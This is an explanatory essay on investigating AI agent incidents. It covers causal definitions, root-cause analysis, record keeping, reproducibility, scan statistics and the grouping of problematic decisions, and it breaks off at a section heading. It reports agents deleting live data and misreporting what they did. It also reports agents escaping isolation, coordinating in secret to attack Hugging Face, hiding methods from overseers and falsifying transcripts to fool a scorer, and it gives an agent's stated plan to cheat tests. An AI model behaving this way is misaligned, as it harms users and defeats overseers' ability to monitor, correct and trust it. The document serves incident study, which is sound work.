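# Investigating why an AI system acted: grouping decisions, tracing causes, and the limits of the record

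## What an investigation of an AI incident has to explain

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm, or broke instructions or limits in a way that could have caused harm. Investigators reconstruct what the system did, find the conditions that led to it, and work out which of those conditions should change. Aviation and medicine have long had formal procedures for this, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls AI incident analysis "nascent". It divides the field into the causal analysis of single events and the search for patterns across many.

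Many recent incidents involve agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call and then acts on the results. Agents can delete files and send payments. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wiped the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a freeze on code changes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of this kind. In 62 of the 72 incidents in the study that did real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

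Other cases look worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions", in the words of The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. "Deliberately" is a claim about why the agents acted, and an investigation has to support it with evidence. A model can take a bad action for a harmless reason, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, and researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly come up with benign explanations.

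### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

A language model reads text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. It cannot delete anything on its own, so an agent also needs a program around the model, called the scaffolding. The scaffolding puts together the text that the model reads, starting with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a web page, the scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and continues. This loop runs until the model writes a final answer or something outside the loop stops it.

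A fault in the scaffolding alone can make an agent fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding doesn't show it all of the error messages.

The transcript of a run contains the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and their outputs. The model's text may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. This can reveal a great deal. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that explicitly wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat a test by skipping the checks on its code.

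A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same from run to run. A large model has billions of them. To produce each piece of text, the model combines its weights with the text so far and computes many more numbers, called activations. The weights and activations together are the model's internals, and an ordinary transcript contains neither. The activations yield probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks that piece at random according to those probabilities. So the same model, given the same text, may delete a database on one run and ask for permission on another.

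### Five questions in one

In an invented case, the owner of an online bookshop asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent has instructions to leave live data alone. It lists the databases, finds one called `orders_test`, writes in its chain of thought that nothing has used this database for months, and deletes it. The database held all the shop's current orders. A developer had moved the live shop onto it during a busy week in spring and never renamed it.

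"Why did it do that?" can mean at least five things here:

- What in the situation triggered the action? The name did. Had the developer renamed the database `orders_live`, the agent would have left it alone.
- What reason did the model give? It wrote that nothing had used the database for months. The agent never checked.
- What computation produced the action? Suppose someone with access to the internals finds that the ending "_test" drove the choice to delete, and that the remark about disuse made no difference to it.
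- What in training made the action likely? The developer of the model had trained it on practice machines where everything with "test" in its name was disposable, and had rewarded it for finishing quickly.
- Why did no safeguard stop it? The agent's account had the right to delete live data, and the owner had switched off the confirmation step because it kept interrupting her.

All five answers are available because the case is invented. A real investigator will have only some of them, and it is tempting to treat one of those as the answer to a question that is still open.

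Even if the investigator has established that the name triggered the deletion, two quite different explanations could remain. The model may have missed every sign that the database was in use, or it may have detected the recent dates in the listing and deleted the database anyway because the task was to free space. The second possibility is far more worrying, but if the model wrote nothing about the dates, both leave the same transcript. EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, presents the same problem. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, so the trigger is clear. But Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not determine which from public information.

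The stated reason in the bookshop is wrong about the database, which was in daily use, and about the model, since the remark did not affect the choice. These errors can occur separately. Even if the database had been idle, the remark might still have had no effect on the choice. How well a stated reason matches what determined the output is called its faithfulness. Agents also give false accounts after the event. Replit's agent misreported what it had done, and Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for having code inspect the final state of the system instead of relying on the agent's word.

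Training explains the model's general tendency, but not why the deletion happened on this day in this shop, because the same training lay behind every run in which nothing went wrong. The missing safeguard explains how a bad command reached the disk, but not why the model issued it. The owner can make her orders safer that same afternoon by removing the model's permission to delete, but this won't change the model itself, in her shop or anyone else's.

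Real investigations split along these lines. The discovery that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, prompted METR to publish a proposal in July 2026 for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal covers the character of the misbehaviour (which models, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, how the agent's reasoning developed) and, separately, its origins, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it. METR then sent people to OpenAI to investigate. Their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, concentrates on what the agents did over about a week in July. It does not cover earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's own investigation process, and its findings do not show what in training made the attack likely.

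### What it takes for one thing to cause another

The usual definition of a cause is counterfactual: X caused Y if, without X, Y would not have happened. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes two kinds of causal claim. Claims of actual causation are about one event, such as "The car's faulty brakes caused the accident", while claims of type causation are general, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer". An investigation begins with one event, but whoever fixes the problem needs a general claim, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

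Since a model draws its output at random, "would not have happened" often has to become "would have happened less often". Wang and colleagues work this way. They treat an incident report as a causal claim, rebuild the situation with the blamed hazard *H* and again without it, and compare how often the harm *h* follows:

τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(not *H*)]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of waiting to observe it. The report's stated cause is correct for a given model if τ is greater than zero. In the Replit case, the blamed hazard was a set of software tests that ran on the live database. Current models wiped live data in about half of the sessions with this hazard and in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary database.

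That is good evidence for a type-causal claim about the hazard. The sessions used current models, and the researchers did not have Replit's logs. About half of the sessions with the shared database ended without harm, so the shared database cannot fully explain why Replit's agent went wrong when it did.

The but-for test can identify joint causes, but people may still disagree about which one to blame. The bookshop's orders would have survived if the database had had a different name or if the agent's account had lacked the right to delete, so the name and the permissions are both but-for causes. The owner may blame the name and the developer may blame the permissions, but the test doesn't rank one above the other. Similarly, in Halpern's example of a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, both are causes. Training can produce the same pattern. After an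 update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may in combination have tipped the model towards flattery, a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote.

The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the owner's request had instead read "delete everything ending in _test", and a standing instruction file had contained the same order. Either instruction alone would have led the agent to delete the database, so removing just one would not have prevented the deletion. By the but-for test, neither instruction caused it.

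An investigator can miss the cause of a deletion when a line in the request and a line in a file are each enough to prompt it. She removes the suspicious line from the request and runs the agent again. The deletion still happens, so she rules that line out. She then restores it, tests the line in the file the same way, and concludes that the instructions had nothing to do with the deletion. To find the cause, she would have had to remove both lines in the same run.

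Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed an account of actual causation meant for such cases. It has three versions and is the most influential account of its kind by citation count, according to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025). The investigator describes the situation as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others, and then works out what would change if one variable had a different value. Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. To test whether X caused Y, the investigator supposes that X had been different while holding any chosen set of other facts as they actually were. If Y would not have happened under at least one such choice, X was a cause, provided that X and Y both occurred and the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without that last condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as the cause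 of a fire.

We can handle backup causes because we are free to hold facts fixed. Suppose a clean-up script was due to delete the `orders_test` database at midnight anyway. The agent's command would then fail the but-for test, because the database would have been deleted without it. But when the script actually ran, there was nothing left to delete. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the agent's command, the database survives, so the command was a cause. The script was not a cause, because without it the agent would still have deleted the database, whatever other facts we held fixed. Halpern makes the point with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

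Changing only one line of the doubled instruction never saves the database, whichever facts we hold fixed, but changing both lines does. Halpern's version therefore counts the pair of lines as the cause and each line as part of a cause. The earlier versions counted each line as a cause by itself. Halpern sees some merit in both answers.

The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model of the situation, and they say the argument should be about which model represents the situation better. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) adds that people's causal judgements differ even when they agree on all the equations.

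Suzy counts as the cause because the causal model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. In the case of the doubled instruction, the matching variable would be which of the two lines the AI model's computation acted on. If it acted only on the request, and would have acted on the file only if the request had been absent, then the request was the cause and the file was a spare, like Billy's rock. The transcript contains both lines but doesn't show which one the computation acted on. Only access to the model's internals could show that directly, and even that might not.

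### Three groups of factors

Investigators need to know where to look for causes as well as how to define them, so Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. It is based on the idea that a pilot's slip is the last in a chain of causes that leads back to the airline. Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain but replace the four levels with three groups of factors.

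System factors stay the same wherever people use an agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much power, or false information on a web page. Cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm, are failures to observe something, understand it, decide well, or carry out the decision.

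In the bookshop case, the agent's training on disposable test machines is a system factor. The misleading name and excessive permissions are contextual factors. The unchecked assumption that the database was idle is a cognitive error, probably one of understanding, since the agent drew a conclusion from too little information. The grouping is useful mainly because it helps identify who can address each factor. For example, the shop can rename its own databases, but only the model's developer can retrain the model.

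Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and they say explicitly that they do not assume human-like cognition. The statement "the agent misunderstood the name" therefore describes what the agent visibly did. It also suggests a hypothesis about the computation, which investigators still have to test.

The borders between the groups are also soft. The reward that a developer sets for an agent is part of the system, but it expresses the goal of a task, which is context. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best suggests a remedy. That is sensible for prevention, though two teams following the advice could file the same factor differently. And something has dropped out on the way from aviation. Two of the four aviation levels concern the organisation and its supervisors, and neither has a group of its own among the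 three. The owner's decision to switch off the confirmation step can go in as a design choice or as a feature of the context, and either label loses the fact that she was in charge and found the safeguard annoying. (Systems-based accident analysis, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI, gives such failures of control a more central place.)

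### The objection to a single root cause

Regulators tend to ask for the root cause of an incident. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a root cause analysis of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not described how to conduct one. Many people who study accidents think asking for a root cause is a mistake.

Richard Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster requires several small failures to combine. Each failure is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. He argues that naming one of them the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific, not a technical understanding of the failure.

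*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows what happens when investigators settle on a single root cause. In the "five whys", a method popular in hospitals, investigators ask why an incident happened, then ask why of each answer, and treat the fifth answer as the root cause. Suppose a patient receives another patient's medicine because nobody checked the wristband. Nobody checked it because it was missing, and it was missing because the printer had broken. The printer broke because a label jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was poorly designed. So the hospital buys a better printer. Another team could start with two patients with similar names sharing a room and, just as logically, end with the hospital's working culture. A fuller diagram of the same incident has more than 75 causes and contributing factors, but a single chain of whys leads to action on only one.

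But if every failure was necessary, as Cook argues, then removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. An investigator can therefore name the one that is easiest to remove, as long as nobody mistakes it for the full explanation. Card similarly says that a perfect control would do the most good near the harm. If staff could not give a medicine without checking the wristband, the printer and everything behind it would no longer matter for preventing a repeat. In the bookshop, that control is an account without permission to delete live data.

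Cook would answer that the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway, because the small failures in a complex system keep changing, and that fixes at the end of the causal chain add complexity. This seems less convincing for AI agents than for hospitals. Copies of the same model work in many places at once, and some of those places will have misnamed databases. Wang and colleagues found that agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the blamed cause was removed. The second figure somewhat overstates how well removing the cause works, since the researchers designed each control so that the harm could not occur without the hazard. The first figure matters more because it shows that new models still make mistakes when they meet hazards that have already been reported.

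A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident possible or more likely without being its only cause. A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent the incident and others like it, and there may be several, or no single one. Which cause counts as a root cause depends on which incidents count as "others like it". Renaming `orders_test` would protect one database, so the name is a contributing factor. Removing the right to delete would protect all the live data in this shop, and changing the training would, if it worked, protect other shops as well. Analysts who don't state which incidents they mean to prevent will choose by habit, and their habits differ. Where a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues label the incident with the one closest to the agent's decision, whereas the five whys method leads to the one furthest from it.

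Even a well-chosen cause doesn't help unless a remedy acts on it. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) think root cause analysis has real potential, but in *The problem with root cause analysis* they describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses were in the room, one of them brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

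## Collecting the records and finding every related case

The bookshop's owner learns of the deletion when customers write to ask where their parcels are. By then the agent's session has ended, the database no longer exists, and the model's developer may have replaced it with a newer version. The material somebody saved beforehand determines how many of the five questions anyone can still answer.

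She also doesn't know whether this was the only deletion. The same agent may have deleted other live databases, in her shop or someone else's, without anyone noticing. So before investigators analyse causes, they have to secure the records of the known case and look for others.

### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the records that investigators need into activity logs, documentation of the system together with access to it, and information about the agent's tools. These are the main items, with the question that each would help to answer in the bookshop:

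| Record | Why investigators need it | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts, including the system prompt | They fix what the agent was supposed to do | Did the instruction to leave live data alone reach the model? |
| Tool calls and their outputs | They contain the evidence that the agent gathered | Did the listing include recent dates? |
| Logs of the scaffolding | The scaffolding can cut or change text on its way to the model | Did the dates get through? |
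| Raw chain of thought | It contains the reasons the model wrote down at the time | Did the model mention the dates? |
| Model version and change log | An update may have introduced the fault | Did last month's version ask before deleting? |
| Sampling settings | Reruns need the same conditions | How often does this setup end in a deletion? |
| Timestamps | They give the order of events and allow comparison with other people's logs | Did an order come in a minute before the deletion? |
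| State of the environment, before and after | It establishes the harm and lets investigators rebuild the scene | Which databases existed, and who could delete them? |
| The model itself | Reruns and any study of the internals require it | Which part of the name affected the choice? |

The scaffolding logs are easy to overlook. Suppose the database server returned forty lines, with the recent dates in the last twenty, and the scaffolding passed only the first twenty to the model to save space. An investigator who had only the server's log would conclude that the model had ignored the recent dates, when it had never received them. Ezell and colleagues therefore want a separate log of inputs and outputs for each component, including any filter and any second model that checks the first model's answers.

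The developer never had some of the other records. For example, the agent's owner may be the only person who knows which rights she gave it and which settings she changed. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such diagnostic information, as many software companies already do after a crash.

Much of the material is private. A complete log of the bookshop run might well include customers' names and addresses. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted log in the incident report, along with the exact model version and any settings that aren't sensitive. The developer would keep the complete records and hand them over if the case warranted it, which works only if the records still exist. In 2025, when Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected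 a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This seems right, since with 30-day storage the log would be gone by the time a harm surfaced five weeks later.

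### Summaries and compaction

Developers often show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. If the bookshop agent had written "Last write was today? Probably a backup job. Nobody uses this. Delete," a summary might read "The agent judged the database to be unused and removed it." The summary is fair, but it omits the remark about the last write, from which an investigator could tell whether the model missed the dates or noticed them and went ahead.

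Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) saw the raw text, but their published account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, still has this problem. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 raw excerpts. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. Beside one paraphrase, they warn that they may have misread the agent's plan. They left out another excerpt because a paraphrase would have looked more precise than their understanding was.

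In one of the surviving raw excerpts, an agent considered keeping a method off the agents' shared message board "to avoid swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues thought "service patch" might mean a software fix or might refer loosely to a wider range of human responses. Readers can weigh both interpretations because they have the agent's exact words, whereas someone paraphrasing the excerpt would have had to choose one.

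Agents also rely on summaries of their own earlier work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the scaffolding replaces the older part of the transcript with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The model then works from the shorter version, though a log may still contain the full text.

Anthropic studied a run of its model Claude Mythos 5 that lasted almost 1,900 actions and included two compactions. Researchers paused the saved transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. For a long stretch before the first compaction, between about 5% and 25% of its answers said they might. The share fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, jumped to about 40% after the second, and then settled near 30%. Anthropic notes the jumps without explaining them. Summaries that dropped or restored the model's doubt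 could produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

An investigator who has only the full log of such a run may assume that the model still had everything from action 80 in its context at action 1,700. To prevent this, the developer also has to keep each compacted text and mark where it replaced the original.

### Why a run doesn't repeat exactly

A computer can repeat the random picks that go into a model's output because it generates them from a starting number, called the seed. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours the most likely pieces of text, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely one. So the same model with the same text, seed and temperature should in principle produce the same output.

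In practice, two runs of a model on the same input often produce different text. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In the standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the numbers inside the model in a different order when it is busy. If two options for the next piece of text are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Each run then continues from different text, so the outputs diverge further.

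The surroundings also change as web pages get new content and databases fill up. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent was reading messages from hundreds of others, so replaying one run exactly would have required replaying all of them.

If the developer has kept the exact text and the exact model, an investigator can rerun the model from the moment before the deletion as often as she likes and count how often it deletes. She can also recompute the activations, apart from rounding differences, by running the saved text through the saved weights, so nobody has to store them during the run. Neither method works with a summary of the text or a newer version of the model.

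Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written, but they could not test any explanation on the model that wrote it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had, in its own words, "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The restriction was a sensible precaution because the model had just helped to break into another company.

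### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. From July 8 to July 13, 2026, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk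 and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI was slow to realise that the attackers were its own agents, even though a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

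By then some evidence was gone. Agents had used a different message board in June, but every message on it was erased on July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store while dealing with a security hole there. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before that date. Incident responders want to shut down and clean up systems that investigators want left as they were. Copying the old store before the switch would have preserved the messages for investigators and still let responders do their work.

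OpenAI copied the main board on July 20. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system behind the board by July 19, so they might have been able to delete or edit messages before anyone copied them. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion in the transcripts they had and think material changes are unlikely. But they don't rule them out, because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

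The copy contained about 20 million entries. Around 1.2 million of these were communication between agents, mostly fragments of larger files. After piecing the fragments back together, the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files.

### Which transcripts to read

The messages show only what the agents told one another. Wijk and colleagues needed the transcripts to find out what the agents did and how they reasoned, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

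They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems or to the security holes the agents had used. This kind of search mostly finds the kinds of activity that the searchers already know about.

The investigators then checked how much of the activity this set covered. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the author for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the search more thoroughly and found six. It then took a larger sample, traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The first two searches used the same 15 messages and the same archive but gave coverage of 20% and 40%,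 so a coverage estimate depends on the quality of the search as well as the completeness of the archive.

OpenAI then used a simpler criterion and provided all 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from July 7 to July 13 that contained the message board's address. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the first 285 were not in the second set.

The larger set allowed Wijk and colleagues to correct some errors. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. The researchers also learned at this point that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

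Even the larger set consists almost entirely of agents that took part, which matters when asking why they did. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and at least 30% of them had impossible tasks, that makes at least 6,000 agents, assuming the tasks were evenly spread. Only about 1,200 agents of any kind used the board, so most agents with impossible tasks apparently did not join. Perhaps they never came across the board, ran out of budget first, or declined. An investigator would have to read a sample of their transcripts to find out, and a search for the board's address excludes them.

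### Measuring what is missing

Wijk and colleagues repeated the coverage check on the larger set. They again drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had AI agents, which can make mistakes, search the transcripts for the action that produced each message. They traced 93 messages to the exact action and six only to the agent that wrote them. They couldn't trace the remaining message to either.

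Some of the six messages date from after the agent's transcript breaks off. Two come from a period lost when the agent's machine was reset to an earlier state, which wiped the recent part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it. The messages survived on the board, where the agent later found them and wrote in its chain of thought that it didn't remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it.

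How much confidence can 100 checks support? Suppose first that they had traced every message. If a share *p* of all messages came from agents outside the data set, the chance of drawing 100 messages without hitting one of these is

(1 − *p*)^100

If *p* is 3%, the chance of finding no misses in 100 checks is just under 5%. So after 100 checks without a miss, the true miss rate may still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call the general form of this the rule of three, where the upper limit after *n* checks without a miss is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 checks without a miss.

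One of the 100 messages had no identifiable author, which raises the limit to about 4.7%. "Well over 95%" is a fair best estimate given the other 99, but the sample alone only just supports a figure of at least 95%.

The check also covers only what agents wrote on that one board. Agents communicated in other places too, including some outside the package store. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the store, and Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't investigate it closely. A random sample of messages from the board can't test that estimate.

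### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it is hard to tell which agent had an idea first and which copied it.

Wijk and colleagues worked out the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, such as when a web server's reply included the time. They spaced the steps evenly between two such moments. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 300, step 250 gets the time 14:15. These estimates can be wrong if one step is slow. If step 210 had been a command that ran for 25 minutes, the true time of step 250 would have been about 14:27.

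To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the neighbouring times. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times cluster and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. Ten had been timed by clock readings, which were right to within seconds, and ten by estimates, which were right to within a few minutes.

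The timestamps are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less reliable for deciding which agent did something first. The report credits one agent with spreading a particular technique, but at least three others seem to have managed it earlier without others adopting it. One explanation Wijk and colleagues consider is that their timestamps are wrong.

False entries are more troubling than missing ones. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents tampered with the record of some tool calls, so the transcript did not match what happened on the machine. According to their chains of thought, they hoped to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts, but OpenAI's scorer did not read them. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

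The figure of 96 is a minimum. An earlier scan for deception had not picked up the tampering, and the scan designed to find it still missed at least one case the investigators knew about. More skillful tampering would also be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues argue that the agents would have needed to improve a great deal to erase all signs of tampering, and that some intermediate attempts should have turned up. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on their having found no intermediate attempts, and the search was largely automatic.

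Agents also edited logs on their own machines, but this didn't affect the investigation because a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts that the investigators used. Records are more useful when the agent can't reach them, and more useful still when they belong to someone else. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day.

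### Anthropic's search for further cases

Wijk and colleagues knew of an attack and wanted to find everyone involved, whereas Anthropic had to find out whether any incidents had occurred. In the summer of 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems.

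Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the tests with internet access, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents missed one set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while putting together transcripts for METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A better reader of transcripts would not have helped here, because nobody had given it the right ones. The only protection against this kind of error is to question how the transcripts were collected. It also mattered that Anthropic had kept its test records for seven months, because this let it find a January incident in August. Under the 30-day default for users' data, those records would have been gone by March.

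Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including runs from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude's review of those turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents this huge scan as necessary to find the incidents. According to Anthropic, the smaller search found three and the staff's preparations for METR led to the fourth, so the huge scan added none. But the article makes a good point that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it knows of the incident, and finding out takes substantial resources.

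### The arithmetic of rare events

A scan's recall is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Even if a scan does well on both measures, nearly all of its flags can be false alarms.

Take a million transcripts of which 100 contain an incident, and a scan with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- It flags 95 of the 100 true cases and misses five.
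- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, which is 9,999.
- That makes 10,094 flags, of which 95 are true, or 0.94%.

The scan cuts the number of records to read to about a hundredth and keeps nearly all the true cases. But true cases are still rare among these flags, so someone who reads 100 of them at random will most likely find one or none, and may wrongly conclude that the scan is useless.

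If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of true cases in the whole pile, the share of flags that are true is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add five true cases and leave the share of flags that are true just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags beside the 95 true ones, so nearly half of all flags would be true.

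This is why Anthropic used two stages. Suppose a second reader with the same error rates goes through the 10,094 flags. It passes about 90 true cases and 100 false ones, few enough for people to read in full, but it misses five more true cases, bringing the total missed to ten. The calculation also assumes that the two readers make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to miss the same incidents and flag the same harmless transcripts, the second reader changes little.

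Missed cases are hard to count. In the example, five incidents remain among the 989,906 transcripts that the first scan did not flag. An investigator who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of them.

Anthropic's scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is some evidence of good recall, but four is a small number. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a scan that misses just over half of all incidents would still catch four out of four about 5% of the time. Recall on unknown incidents could be even lower than this suggests, because the people who designed the scan knew what the four incidents looked like. A first stage that looks for internet addresses would also miss an agent that did its damage locally, like the one in the bookshop.

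Wijk and colleagues could measure their coverage because they had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts, and could look up entries from one in the other. Anthropic's published account describes no second record. Investigators without one can plant artificial incidents among the records they scan and count how many the scan finds, although these may be easier to spot than real incidents. They can also ask outside organisations to search their own server logs for activity by the developer's agents, then check whether the scan flagged the same runs.

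## Grouping problematic decisions

After searching for further cases, investigators have a set of transcripts in which an agent did something it should not have done. These cases tend to look like noise when read one at a time. An agent that edits a forbidden file once may leave the same file alone on its next nine runs, and investigators cannot tell from the one bad run whether anything in the situation mattered. But if they have sixty bad runs, and most of them share a condition that is uncommon among the other runs, they have a lead.

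Sometimes the condition is mundane. *Introducing Docent* (2025) presents a tool that Meng, Huang and colleagues built at Transluce, a research lab, to analyse agents' transcripts. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o was solving 68.6% of the tasks in InterCode, a coding benchmark. In some of the failures, the agent had tried to use software packages that the test machine didn't have. Transluce reports that GPT-4o solved 78% with the packages added. Someone who read only one of those transcripts could easily have concluded that the task was too hard for the model.

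Decision clustering means grouping problematic decisions that may share a cause, using features such as their situation, action or stated reason. An investigator must first decide what counts as one case and what makes two cases alike.

### What counts as one case

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on other organisations' websites. According to The Insider, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site. An investigator could count the 20 actions, count the runs that produced them, or treat the episode as one faulty test. If a single fault caused all 20, counting actions would make that fault look far more widespread than it was.

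Busy agents cause the same distortion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agent that handed out hundreds of tasks in the Hugging Face attack sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board during its active periods. Counting assignments gives this agent far more weight than an agent that posted once, while counting runs gives them equal weight.

A third option is to count decision points, the places in a transcript where the model could have acted differently. This takes more work, because someone has to define what counts as a decision point and find every instance. But the count also includes the times when an agent came across a forbidden file and left it alone, and an investigator needs those to know whether the bad decisions were unusual.

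### What makes two cases alike

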